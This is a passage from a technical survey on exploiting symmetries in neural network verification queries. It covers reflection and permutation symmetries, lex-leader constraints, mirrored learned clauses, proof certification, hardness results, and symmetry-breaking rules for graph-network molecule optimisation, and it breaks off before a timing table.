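A solver that only tries exchanging variables would miss this symmetry, because it changes a sign. Hojny reports that automatic detection mostly covers permutations, and adds a method for detecting reflections to the optimisation solver SCIP. The method reflects each variable about the middle of its range, which need not be zero. For example, suppose x2 lies between 0 and 2 and the neurons are ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1). The map x2 → 2 − x2 swaps the two neurons. The definition includes the constant c to cover such cases.

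Now change a single weight of the original toy network, so that h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.99·x2). The largest y is 2.01, at the input (1, 1), so the query y ≥ 2.5 is still UNSAT. But reversing x2 now produces the row (1, 0.99), which belongs to neither neuron. Another linear map does swap the two neurons, namely

(x1, x2) → (x1 + 0.01·x2, −x2).

It maps the corner (1, 1) to (1.01, −1), which is outside the box, so it fails the first condition. The only symmetry the query has left is the identity.

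Changing the input region alone can also break the symmetry. If the weights stay the same but x2 is restricted to values between 0 and 1, the largest y is still 2 and the query is still UNSAT, but negating x2 can lead out of the region. Losing the symmetry does not matter in this example, because the restriction also removes one of the two mirror-image cases. When x2 ≥ 0, the case with h1 inactive and h2 active contains only the origin, where both neurons output 0.

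### Reordering the neurons of a network

A network's weights also have symmetries, which are changes that leave the computed function the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a network with one hidden layer, for instance, any permutation P of the hidden neurons turns the weights (W₁, W₂) into (PW₁, W₂P⁻¹) without affecting the outputs. Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor, as above, also leaves the outputs unchanged.

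Such reorderings do not make a query's activation patterns copies of one another, even when they far outnumber the patterns. The neurons in the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network can be ordered in (50!)^6, or about 8 × 10^386, ways, while the network has about 2 × 10^90 conceivable activation patterns. But a reordering leads from one set of weights to another. It matches each pattern of the old query with one pattern of the new query, so the number of cases stays the same.

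In the toy network, listing h2 before h1 changes the rows of the first-layer matrix to (1, −1) and (1, 1). Restoring the original matrix also requires changing the sign of x2. In general, a symmetry of a query is a reordering of the neurons for which some map of the inputs undoes the change to the weights. Very few networks have such a map, although the neurons of any network can be reordered.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) identifies ways to change a network's weights without changing its function, beyond permutation and rescaling, that arise when layers follow one another. Knowing that two networks compute the same function could save a verifier from proving the same property twice, but it doesn't relate the cases within a single query to each other.

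### Symmetric functions with asymmetric layers

A network can compute a symmetric function even if no permutation of its neurons reflects the symmetry. Bökman and Kahl give the example of a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, ReLU(x1), whose output weight is 0. The output is always 0, so exchanging x1 and x2 doesn't change it. But the exchange would turn the hidden neuron into ReLU(x2), which the network does not contain.

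The output need not be constant. For x between −1 and 1, the network

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

computes |x|, which is the same for x and −x. The second neuron is always active, so there are two cases, one for each phase of the first neuron. Replacing x by −x exchanges these cases, but it does so by turning an active neuron into an inactive one, and no permutation of neurons can do that.

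If f(−x) = f(x) and the property is also unchanged when x is replaced by −x, a verifier could still restrict its search to x ≥ 0. But it would first have to establish the symmetry of f. Checking whether f(g(x)) = f(x) for every allowed x is itself a verification query about two copies of the network, and it may be harder than the original query. The four conditions avoid this extra query because they can be checked by comparing weights rather than functions.

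In some cases, a symmetric function implies symmetric layers. Bökman and Kahl prove this for networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and weight matrices that are both square and invertible. The theorem does not cover the network with output weight 0 because its matrices are not invertible.

### Approximate symmetry

Training often produces networks that are almost symmetric. Bökman and Kahl trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset and compared their outputs for each image and its mirror image. The last column gives the average difference relative to the size of the outputs:

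| Training method | Accuracy | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.41 |
| Mirrored images added to the training data | 90.1% | 0.28 |
| The same, plus a penalty for different outputs | 89.2% | 0.063 |
| Mirrored images, with symmetry built into the layers | 89.9% | 0.0000013 |

The difference in the last row is probably rounding error, since that network's layers contain exact mirror images of their own filters. The weights in the other networks do not match exactly. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) similarly reports that networks with certain symmetries built in satisfied them to machine precision after training, while unconstrained and ordinary convolutional networks showed large errors for rotations and reflections.

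Treating an approximate symmetry as exact is unsound. In the toy network with the weight 0.99, the output is at most 2 when x2 ≤ 0. If a verifier copied this bound to the other half of the box, it would report UNSAT for the query y ≥ 2.005, even though the input (1, 1) gives y = 2.01.

Copying the bound from one half to the other would be sound with an added error bound that holds for all inputs. In this network, y changes by at most 0.02 when x2 changes sign, so the bound of 2 for one half gives a bound of 2.02 for the other. This is enough to prove that y stays below 2.5. The differences in the table cannot be used this way because they are averages over sample images and do not bound the worst case.

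### Duplicate neurons

If two neurons have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, swapping them meets all four conditions, with g as the identity map on inputs. The swap exchanges the two patterns in which one neuron is active and the other inactive, but neither pattern can occur because the two neurons always have the same phase.

The same is true of any symmetry with g(x) = x for every input x. The pattern of g(x) is the permuted pattern of x, but g(x) and x are the same input, so the two patterns are equal. A symmetry can therefore relate different cases that actually occur only if it moves some inputs.

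A verifier can still save work on duplicate neurons by merging them or using one phase variable for both, even if their outgoing weights differ. If those weights are 3 and −1, a single neuron with outgoing weight 2 has the same effect, although swapping the original neurons would change the output.

### A convolutional network and one image

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Consider a row of four pixels that wraps around at the ends, with a neuron

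hᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − 2·xᵢ₊₁)

at each position, where x5 means x1. The output is the sum of the four neurons. If every pixel can be anything from 0 to 1, the query has four symmetries, which shift the row by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. They leave 16, 2, 4 and 2 patterns unchanged, so the 16 conceivable patterns form 24/4 = 6 orbits.

A local robustness query allows only inputs in a small box around one image. If the image is (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) and each pixel can change by up to 0.1, shifting the row by one place would put a pixel near 0.9 where the box requires one near 0.2, so the shift is no longer a symmetry. For the image (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8), a shift by two places is still a symmetry because it leaves the image unchanged, but few photographs have such a pattern.

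Keeping the image in place and shifting only the changes to its pixels also fails for the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9). This shift always preserves the box if every pixel may change by the same amount. But the second condition requires the neurons' z values at the unchanged image to be the same after the shift. Here they are −0.8, −0.5, −1.3 and 0.5, so the condition is not met.

Convolutional networks used in practice often lack exact shift symmetry because most pad the edges of the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, and many end in a dense layer that has separate weights for each position. Edges can also disrupt symmetry that is built into a network. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* tested one such network for symmetry under quarter turns and found an error of about 10^−15 far from the edge of its domain, but about 0.1 when the test included points closer to the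 edge.

The width of an image can also affect mirror symmetry. Some layers compute an output only at every second position, starting at the left edge. If the width is even, they stop one pixel short of the right edge, so a mirrored image is sampled at different positions. Bökman and Kahl trained networks on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with a penalty for differences between mirror images. The relative difference was 0.07 for images 224 pixels wide and 0.002 for images 225 pixels wide.

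### A graph network whose graph is unknown

Graph networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. They use the same weights for every node and give the same result however the nodes are numbered. *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* (Zhang, Walz and colleagues, 2023) studies problems in which a solver must find both the graph and its node features. A 0-1 variable for each pair of nodes records whether an edge connects them.

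Renumbering the nodes permutes the features and the edge variables together. If the allowed values are the same for all nodes and the property concerns the graph as a whole, every renumbering is a symmetry. A graph with 10 nodes then has 10! = 3,628,800 renumbering symmetries. If the property concerns one particular node, only the 9! = 362,880 renumberings that keep that node in place are symmetries.

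Fixing the graph removes most of these symmetries. Zhang and colleagues point out that a graph network with a fixed graph is equivalent to an ordinary dense network. A renumbering is then a symmetry only if it maps the graph to itself, and the numbers for four nodes with identical ranges are as follows:

| Input graph | Renumberings that are symmetries |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 24 |
| Every node connected to every other | 24 |
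| Ring | 8 |
| Chain | 2 |

A solver is given only variables and constraints, so these symmetries may be hard for it to detect. In one problem from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the graph has four nodes and the corresponding mixed-integer program has 1,027 variables. The 24 renumberings of the nodes are a tiny fraction of the possible permutations of those variables.

### Two copies of one network

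Some properties compare two runs of the same network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies global robustness, which requires that any two allowed inputs x and x′ whose entries differ by at most ε produce outputs that differ by at most δ. Most methods use two copies of the network, one for each input. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) treats the two copies as one large network with twice as many inputs, so the definition of a symmetry applies unchanged.

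Swapping x with x′, and the two copies of every neuron with each other, is a symmetry of the query. Both copies have the same weights, and the swap changes neither the distance between x and x′ nor the condition |f(x) − f(x′)| > δ. This holds for every network. The symmetry has order two, meaning that applying it twice changes nothing.

Exchanging the two copies can at best halve the number of cases. Two copies with n neurons each have 4^n conceivable patterns together, and the exchange only leaves a pattern unchanged if both copies agree, which happens in 2^n patterns. The patterns therefore form (4^n + 2^n)/2 orbits. For two copies of the toy network, this gives 10 orbits instead of 16 separate patterns.

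Some methods, such as the one in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), add a variable for the difference between the two copies of each neuron. Exchanging the copies reverses the sign of these variables, so in this encoding the exchange is a reflection as well as a permutation. Fukuda and colleagues split cases by the sign of such a difference, so the two halves of the first split are mirror images if the query itself is symmetric.

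Small changes to the property can remove the symmetry. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) verifies networks made of Boolean gates, using a version of global robustness which requires that if the network is confident about x, every similar x′ has the same label. A counterexample needs high confidence only for x, so swapping x and x′ may produce a pair that is not a counterexample. Requiring high confidence for both inputs would restore the symmetry but weaken the property.

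The two copies also have to be identical. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) stacks a network with a circuit, a part of the same network that is supposed to explain its behaviour. Both receive the same inputs, and the query concerns how far apart their outputs can be. Exchanging the two is not a symmetry, because the circuit's copy replaces the neurons outside the circuit with constants.

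### Why independent weights have no symmetry

Suppose all of a network's weights and biases are independent draws from continuous distributions, or given values plus independent continuous noise. If the input region is a box in which every input can vary, then with probability one the query's only symmetry is the identity.

The proof starts with the inputs. An affine map that takes a box onto itself must take corners to corners and sides to sides, so it can only exchange inputs and reflect them about the middle of their ranges, rescaling them if the exchanged ranges differ in length. For d inputs there are 2^d·d! such maps, which is 8 for the toy network and 3,840 for an ACAS Xu network.

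The second condition requires any of these maps other than the identity to turn the weight row of each first-layer neuron into the row of some neuron. If that is a different neuron, two independently drawn rows have to match exactly under the map. If it is the same neuron, its weights have to satisfy an equation. For example, a reflection of x2 requires the weight w of x2 to equal −w, so w must be zero. Each of these coincidences has probability zero, and there are finitely many maps and neurons, so the probability that any of them occurs is also zero.

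That leaves only the identity map on the inputs. Any nontrivial permutation of neurons would then require two neurons in the same layer to have identical incoming weights and biases, which again has probability zero. With 32-bit weights the probabilities are not exactly zero, but whole rows are still extremely unlikely to match when neurons have many inputs.

This argument depends on the box. Bökman and Kahl consider networks with one hidden layer, no biases, as many neurons as inputs and an invertible first-layer matrix. If the inputs are unlimited, a linear map of the inputs can produce any permutation of neurons with equal output weights. Rescaling can make all positive output weights 1 and all negative ones −1. A network with ten neurons and only positive output weights therefore has 10! symmetries, however irregular its weights are. The map that swapped the neurons in the toy network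 with the weight 0.99 was a symmetry of this kind, and it failed only because it did not preserve the box.

A symmetry therefore needs weights that are equal by design, as in convolutional layers, graph networks and pairs of copies of the same network. It must also preserve the input region and the property. Collision avoidance, for example, should be the same task when left and right are swapped, and the swap would preserve a property that involves only distance, speeds and the score for "clear of conflict". But the ACAS Xu networks have ordinary dense layers, which do not force the weights for left and right to match.

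## How a symmetry lets a solver skip cases

A solver can use the symmetries of a query before the search, by adding constraints that exclude symmetric copies of other patterns, or during the search, by copying learned clauses or skipping branches.

### Lex-leader constraints

*Symmetry-Breaking Predicates for Search Problems* (Crawford, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1996) proposed what became the standard way to exclude symmetric copies in advance. Each activation pattern is written as a string, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, in a fixed order of the neurons. The lex-leader of an orbit is the string that comes last in dictionary order, so 10 is chosen over 01. For each symmetry, the solver adds a constraint that the pattern must not come before its image under that symmetry.

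In the toy network, reflecting x2 swaps the two phases. The constraint (p1, p2) ≥ (p2, p1) excludes only the pattern 01, so it is equivalent to the single clause p1 ∨ ¬p2.

Lex-leader constraints are sound because they never exclude every counterexample. If a counterexample exists, applying every symmetry of the query to it gives finitely many counterexamples, and at least one of them has the largest pattern. No symmetry can make that pattern larger, so it meets all the constraints. The argument requires every constraint to use the same order of neurons. If a solver also added ¬p1 ∨ p2, which comes from the opposite order, it would exclude both 01 and 10 and could miss every counterexample.

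Each symmetry adds one constraint, which can result in too many constraints. Sometimes most are redundant. Luks and Roy show in *The Complexity of Symmetry-Breaking Formulas* that for all n! permutations of n variables, the n − 1 clauses p1 ≥ p2, p2 ≥ p3 and so on are enough. They also construct groups for which exponentially many constraints remain after all redundant ones are removed. Even checking whether a given string is the largest in its orbit is coNP-complete in general.

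Practical tools therefore add constraints for only some symmetries, which is still sound but leaves more copies. According to *BreakID* (2016), the older tool Shatter uses only generators, a small set of symmetries from which all others can be composed. For a ring of four neurons, the shift by one place generates all the shifts. The constraint for that shift alone leaves 9 of the 16 patterns, while constraints for all the shifts leave 6, one per orbit.

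The order of the splits can determine whether a constraint saves any work. In the toy search, the solver splits h1 first and proves that it is active. This makes the clause p1 ∨ ¬p2 true, so the clause has no further effect and the tree still has three leaves. If the solver splits h2 first, it proves that h2 is active, and the clause then forces h1 to be active too, so the tree has two leaves.

### Mirror images of learned clauses

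A solver can instead leave the query unchanged and, whenever it learns a clause, add the clause's image under any symmetry of the query. This is sound because the symmetry maps the query onto itself. Relabelling every line of the clause's derivation therefore gives a derivation that also starts from constraints of the query and ends in the clause's image.

In the toy network, the solver rules out "h1 inactive" because y is then equal to h2, and

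h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

Replacing x2 by −x2 and swapping the neurons turns this into a proof that "h2 inactive" is impossible:

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

The solver does not have to find the second proof. As soon as it learns "h1 is active", it adds "h2 is active", and only one case remains:

| Fixed phases | Upper bound on y | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split h1 |
| h1 inactive | 2 | closes, and the solver learns p1 and its image p2 |
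| h1 active, h2 active | 2 | closes |

The tree now has two leaves instead of three.

A large group could produce more mirror images than a solver can handle. *Symmetric Explanation Learning* (Devriendt, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2017) adds an image only when the image would restrict the current search, which means that all its literals, or all but one, are already false. The paper reports that this was the first method of its kind to compete with constraints added in advance.

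Copying clauses also works when only part of a query is symmetric. In *Exploiting Isomorphic Subgraphs in SAT*, Ivrii and Strichman (2021) point out that a solver can copy a clause as long as the query contains the symmetric counterparts of the constraints used to derive it. Suppose the toy query also requires x2 ≥ −0.5. The query as a whole is no longer symmetric, but the proof that h1 is active does not use the new condition, so the solver can still conclude that h2 is active. Ivrii and Strichman report around 50% shorter running times in problem domains where solvers had not previously used this technique.

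Combining lex-leader constraints with mirrored clauses can make a solver wrongly report UNSAT. Suppose that all counterexamples to a symmetric query have exactly one of two neurons active, and the solver learns p1 ∨ p2 and ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2. With the lex-leader clause p1 ∨ ¬p2, it can derive p1. If it then adds the mirror image p2, it contradicts ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2 and reports UNSAT, although a counterexample exists. Mirroring p1 is unsound because its derivation used the lex-leader clause, whose own mirror image is not in the query.

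### Skipping equivalent branches

Verifiers that use plain branch and bound learn no clauses, but they can still compare new branches with refuted ones. Let A be a set of fixed phases that the verifier has refuted. If the phases of a new branch include the image of A under some symmetry, the verifier can close the branch without computing a bound. The inverse symmetry would map any counterexample in the new branch to one with the phases A, which the verifier has ruled out.

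After refuting "h1 inactive" in the toy network, the verifier reaches the branch "h1 active, h2 inactive". It skips this branch because the branch contains "h2 inactive", the image of the refuted case. As before, only two leaves need a bound.

In a depth-first search, the verifier has to store at most one refuted branch for each level above the current one. The slow part is finding a symmetry that maps one of them into the current branch, since a large group has too many elements to try them all. Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2024), in *satsuma*, say that methods which keep a SAT solver on asymmetric branches can solve hard combinatorial problems but have too much overhead to be practical as a default.

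### Finding symmetries in a graph

SAT tools find symmetries by turning the formula into a coloured graph. The graph has a node of one colour for each literal and a node of another colour for each clause. An edge joins each literal to its negation and each clause to the literals it contains. An automorphism is a rearrangement of the nodes that preserves edges and colours. The automorphisms of this graph correspond exactly to the symmetries of the formula.

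Take a formula that Ivrii and Strichman use as an example:

(a ∨ ¬c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b).

The program repeatedly gives nodes different colours if their neighbours differ. The nodes a, b and ¬c have three neighbours each, while ¬a, ¬b and c have two. The three-literal clause contains a and b but not ¬c, which separates ¬c from the other two. It also contains c but not ¬a or ¬b, which separates c from those two. Now only a and b share a colour, as do ¬a and ¬b, so the only possible symmetry is to exchange a and b. The program assigns a unique colour to a, refines again, and confirms that the exchange is a symmetry.

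Luks and Roy note that finding these symmetries is equivalent to the graph isomorphism problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, but it is rarely difficult in practice.

Newer tools also look for common types of group, because identifying the structure lets them choose better constraints. BreakID looks for variables that form a matrix with interchangeable rows. Satsuma also detects matrices whose rows and columns are both interchangeable, and Johnson symmetry, which arises when the variables describe the edges of an unknown graph whose nodes can be renumbered. Graph networks with an unknown input graph have this kind of symmetry. In tests by Anders and his co-authors, satsuma found its structures with less overhead than BreakID on every benchmark family, and it improved solving times on problems with Johnson symmetry.

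A more recent version adds only unit clauses, which each contain one literal and so fix one variable. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026), in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, report consistent speedups on highly symmetric problems and negligible slowdowns on others.

### What ReLU queries require

The clauses of a ReLU encoding look the same for every neuron. A tool that treated the inequalities in them as interchangeable labels could therefore swap unrelated neurons and give a wrong answer.

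For example, let h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1 and the condition x2 ≥ x1 + 1.5. The query is whether h1 + h2 can reach 0.8, which it does at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. Every allowed input has x1 ≤ −0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5, so the only possible activation pattern is 01. Adding the clause p1 ∨ ¬p2 would remove that pattern and wrongly make the query UNSAT. The clause is invalid here because the condition on the inputs is not symmetric, even though the clauses for the two neurons look symmetric.

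A symmetry must therefore move each neuron's p, z and h together and map every linear constraint to a constraint of the query. To capture this, the graph needs extra nodes for the real variables and the linear constraints, with edges coloured by coefficient. Two edges may have the same colour only if their coefficients are exactly equal, so 1 and 0.99 need different colours. To find reflections such as x2 → −x2, the graph also needs separate nodes for x2 and −x2, just as it has for a literal and its negation.

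Tools of this kind exist for SMT in general. In *Advances in Symmetry Breaking for SAT Modulo Theories*, Dingliwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) formulate symmetry-breaking constraints over the Boolean variables that stand for theory constraints, and implement them in the solver CVC4. Once the symmetry is known to respect the linear constraints, the SAT part of the solver can use the new clauses like any others.

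For a symmetry of the inputs, a verifier can also add a linear constraint, such as x2 ≥ 0 in the toy network, which a linear program can use directly. But the verifier must choose the same side for inputs and phases. The constraint x2 ≥ 0 implies z1 ≥ z2, so it agrees with the clause p1 ∨ ¬p2. Combining that clause with x2 ≤ 0 instead could remove all counterexamples in the mixed patterns.

### Checking the use of symmetry

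Symmetry breaking is usually a default in mixed-integer programming but not in SAT solving, even though solvers that used it won tracks of the SAT competition in 2013 and 2016, according to *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022). In *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025) suggest that the main obstacle is proof checking. Solvers in the competition must produce proofs that a separate program can check. A lex-leader clause does not follow from the formula, so the proof has to justify it in another way. DRAT, the competition's proof format, can justify breaking one symmetry, but nobody knows whether it can do so for several symmetries in general.

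A newer proof system handles any number of symmetries. For each added constraint, the proof contains a symmetry that turns any solution violating the constraint into a better one in the chosen order. Repeating this must eventually stop, because there are finitely many assignments.

The first version of this system encoded the order as a single inequality with coefficients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For 300 variables, the largest coefficient is 2^299, a number with 91 digits. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues replaced these numbers with auxiliary variables that record whether two strings agree so far. In their experiments, writing the proof then added only a constant factor to the running time. The checker VeriPB supports the new format, and a formally verified program, CakePB, does the final check.

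Mirrored clauses are easier to justify because they follow from the formula. A checker could repeat the original derivation with the variables relabelled, but that would cancel out the work saved by mirroring. *On certifying the UNSAT result of dynamic symmetry-handling-based SAT solvers* proposes a format in which the checker verifies the symmetry and then accepts the mirrored clause without deriving it again. For a ReLU query, such a checker would also have to compare the weights, biases, input region and output condition in exact arithmetic.

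### Pigeons and holes

The pigeonhole formulas are the best evidence of how much symmetry can help a solver. They encode the statement that n + 1 pigeons can each sit in one of n holes without sharing. The variable x(i, j) means that pigeon i is in hole j. One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and for every two pigeons i and k and every hole j, the clause ¬x(i, j) ∨ ¬x(k, j) rules out both being in hole j.

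Resolution is the rule that derives A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x. Clause learning without a theory solver only produces proofs that resolution can reproduce step by step. Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole formulas is exponentially long in the number of holes. Krishnamurthy proposed an extra rule that derives a clause's symmetric counterpart in one step. Schweitzer and Seebach (2021) recount in *Resolution with Symmetry Rule applied to Linear Equations* that Krishnamurthy and Urquhart used this rule to find polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole formulas.

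With 20 holes, one such proof works as follows:

1. Suppose pigeon 2 is in hole 1, pigeon 3 in hole 2, and so on up to pigeon 21 in hole 20. Pigeon 1 has no hole left. In 20 resolution steps, the solver derives a clause saying that these placements cannot all hold.
2. Now drop the assumption about pigeon 2. The clause says that, given the other placements, pigeon 2 cannot be in hole 1. The other holes are full, so another 20 steps give a clause about pigeons 3 to 21 only.
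3. Next, drop the assumption about pigeon 3. The new clause says that it cannot be in hole 2. Swapping holes 1 and 2 gives a mirror image, which says that it cannot be in hole 1 either. The other holes are full, so pigeon 3 has nowhere to go.
4. Continue in the same way. Each pigeon needs 20 resolution steps, and mirror images exclude all but one of the holes that are still free. After pigeon 21, no assumptions are left, which is a contradiction.

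The proof has 420 resolution steps and 190 mirror images, 610 steps in total. For n holes, the number of steps is about 1.5n².

The symmetry rule does not shorten every proof. Gaevoy (2026), in *The Power of Small Symmetries*, lists exponential lower bounds for proofs that use symmetries of the whole input formula or of parts of it. For two decades, researchers have not known whether some formulas still need very long proofs when the rule may also use symmetries among learned clauses. Gaevoy also shows that some formulas that are exponentially hard for resolution have short proofs with the symmetry rule, even when each symmetry moves at most three variables.

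### What linear arithmetic changes

Resolution bounds do not automatically apply to ReLU verifiers, which can also add up inequalities. If the pigeonhole query requires the variables for each of the n holes to sum to at most 1, then all the variables sum to at most n. The pigeon clauses require the same sum to be at least n + 1. A verifier can find this contradiction by solving one linear program, without splitting cases or using symmetry.

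The encoding still matters. If the query only requires the variables for any two pigeons in the same hole to sum to at most 1, a linear program finds no contradiction, because setting every variable to 1/n (for n ≥ 2) satisfies the constraints. The cutting planes proof system adds a rounding step. From a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1 it derives a + b + c ≤ 1.5, then rounds the bound down to 1 because the variables are whole numbers.

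Symmetry can nevertheless save an exponential number of cases in a ReLU query. For example, phase splits with the triangle relaxation need at least 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) closed cases for the query about 20 copies of the toy network. That query stays the same if we reverse the second input of any copy, which swaps that copy's two neurons, or if we exchange any two copies.

The solver only needs to consider cases in which each copy either has both neurons active or has its first neuron inactive. Up to symmetry, these cases differ only in the number of copies with both neurons active. That number ranges from 0 to 20, so there are 21 cases. A linear program closes each one because every copy contributes at most 2.

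The solver then has to combine the 21 learned clauses. Once the phases in 19 of the copies are fixed, the remaining copy has three possibilities: its first neuron is inactive, its second neuron is inactive, or both are active. Images of the learned clauses exclude all three, so two resolution steps give a clause about the other 19 copies only. Repeating this for fewer and fewer copies produces 210 clauses and finally a contradiction. Each clause takes at most two mirror images and two resolution steps, so the whole proof needs 21 linear programs and at most 840 further steps. The earlier method of bounding each copy separately is also short, with 60 cases, and does not use symmetry.

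### How much a group can save

These large savings depend on large groups, because the 2^k patterns of k neurons form at least 2^k/|G| orbits under a group G with |G| symmetries. For k = 20, the numbers are:

| Symmetries of 20 neurons | \|G\| | 2^20/\|G\| | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symmetry that swaps ten pairs, and the identity | 2 | 524,288 | 524,800 |
| Rotations of a ring | 20 | about 52,429 | 52,488 |
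| All permutations | about 2.4 × 10^18 | less than 1 | 21 |

If the symmetry includes all permutations of the neurons, the solver needs to check only one case for each possible number of active neurons. Rotations alone reduce the number of cases by a factor of about 20, but each extra neuron still nearly doubles it.

Only symmetries that move inputs relate different cases, so the inputs also limit which symmetries are useful. At most 3,840 affine maps take the input box of an ACAS Xu network onto itself. Even if the network had all of these symmetries, a solver could use them to reduce the number of cases by at most a factor of 3,840, slightly less than the factor of 2^12 it could gain by fixing 12 phases without splitting on them.

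Counting orbits does not settle how long a search takes, since a solver can close many patterns at once. A similar bound holds for proofs. Suppose a resolution proof has L lines and uses symmetries from a group G of the whole query. Replace each line C with its images under all the symmetries in G, which gives at most |G|·L lines. This longer list is an ordinary resolution proof:

- If C is a clause of the query, its images are too.
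- If C follows from clauses A and B by resolution, each image of C follows from the corresponding images of A and B.
- If C is the mirror image of an earlier line D, all images of C are also images of D, so they are already on the list.

If the shortest ordinary proof has R lines, a proof with symmetry therefore needs at least R/|G| lines. The bound also holds if the proof contains conflict clauses from a theory solver, because the symmetries also map the linear derivations of those clauses. If the solver for the 20 copies used only one reflection and the identity, it would still have to close more than 1.7 billion cases.

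The bound does not cover symmetries that hold for only part of a query. Schweitzer and Seebach study formulas built from multipede graphs, some of which have no symmetry except the identity. The formulas still have short proofs when the symmetry rule can use matching subsets of clauses.

### Hard queries without symmetry

Unless P = NP, symmetry cannot make all of verification tractable, because some hard queries have no symmetries. Small changes to the weights can remove every symmetry from a hard query without changing its answer.

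Before adding any noise, Soltanalian builds a network from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. Its largest output is m/3 if the formula has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise, so we can query whether the output reaches m/3 − 1/6. We can then number the neurons from 1 to 4m and add i/(100m²) to the output weight of neuron i. No neuron's output exceeds 2/3, so the network's output changes by less than 0.07, which is too little to change the answer.

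No two neurons now have the same output weight, so a symmetry cannot exchange any of them. It cannot exchange or reflect inputs either, because each input is the only input to at least one neuron, with weight 1 or −1, and either change would alter that neuron's incoming weights. Only the identity remains, and the new weights need only O(log m) bits. A polynomial-time algorithm for all queries with no symmetry other than the identity could therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. This also applies to algorithms that use symmetries of parts of a query, since the hardness result covers every algorithm.

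The noise theorem could show that such queries are not rare, but it does not prove that noisy networks lack symmetry. Continuous noise would remove every symmetry with probability one, but Soltanalian's noise is rounded to a grid, so two weights can end up equal. With a grid spacing of 2^−20, a noise level of 2^−11 and m = 64, about 11 pairs of output weights are equal on average. A symmetry also requires the incoming weights and biases to match, which is much less likely, but the number of pairs grows with m² while the grid may stay the same.

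A finer grid solves this problem. The construction includes an inactive neuron with a weight of 2^−20 only to make the grid fine enough. Reducing this weight to at most 2^−20/m³ adds only O(log m) bits, and the proof of the theorem still works. The probability that any two output weights coincide is then below 0.0001 for m ≥ 64. An incoming weight of exactly zero would also leave a symmetry, but this is even less likely. Almost all noisy versions of these networks therefore have no symmetry, and if NP ⊄ BPP, no complete verifier can answer all such symmetry-free queries in polynomial time.

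## Studies that have used symmetry to verify neural networks

Researchers have used symmetry to remove duplicate input graphs, to check whether a network treats symmetric inputs alike, and to reuse results about vehicles that a network steers. None of these methods reduces computation through symmetry-breaking constraints on neuron phases.

### Duplicate molecules in graph networks

Zhang and colleagues searched for the molecule with the best value of a chemical property, as predicted by a trained graph network. The solver chooses the atoms and bonds, so the graph itself is a decision variable. This problem is mixed-integer optimisation rather than a SAT query, but asking whether any molecule scores above a threshold would make it a verification query with the same constraints.

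A molecule with N atoms can appear in the program up to N! times, once for each way of numbering its atoms. The baseline in the study already contains a constraint that removes some of these copies. It requires every atom except atom 0 to have a bond to an atom with a lower number. Zhang and colleagues add two more rules:

- The features of each atom, such as its element and its number of neighbours, form a 16-digit binary number. Atom 0 must have the smallest of these numbers, or share it.
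- The bonds of each atom form a row of zeros and ones, which starts with the entry for atom 0. Read as binary numbers, the rows must not increase from atom 1 onwards. The comparison between atoms v and v + 1 leaves out the entries for those two atoms.

Without that exception, the second rule would exclude some molecules entirely. In a ring of three atoms, row 1 is 101 and row 2 is 110 under every numbering, so the rows always increase. With the exception, the comparison uses only the first digit, which is 1 in both rows.

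In a chain of four atoms that starts with atom 0, the other three atoms can be numbered in six ways. The second rule allows only the one that numbers them in order along the chain. In one six-node example from the paper, the rules reduce 720 numberings to 4.

At least one numbering of every molecule must satisfy all the constraints, or the solver could miss the best molecule. Zhang and colleagues prove that one does by giving an algorithm that constructs it. A shorter argument also works, because the second rule is a set of lex-leader constraints. Once the first rule has fixed atom 0, all the bonds can be written as one string, with the entries that link atom 0 to higher-numbered atoms first, then those that link atom 1 to higher-numbered atoms, and so on. Some numbering of the other atoms makes this string as large as possible. Swapping the numbers v and v + 1 in that numbering cannot make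 the string larger, which is exactly what the second rule requires. The numbering also meets the baseline constraint, since Zhang and colleagues show that any numbering of a connected graph that obeys the second rule does so.

The rules remove most of the copies. For molecules with five atoms and a composition typical of the chemical dataset QM7, the baseline allows 67,020 solutions and the new rules leave 3,003, or 96% fewer. But between four and seven atoms, the number of remaining solutions still grows by a factor of 7 to 17 with each extra atom, presumably because most of them are different molecules.

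To measure solving time, Zhang and colleagues took five trained networks for each of two datasets and ran the commercial solver Gurobi ten times on each network, with a limit of 10 hours per run. The results for the big-M encoding are:

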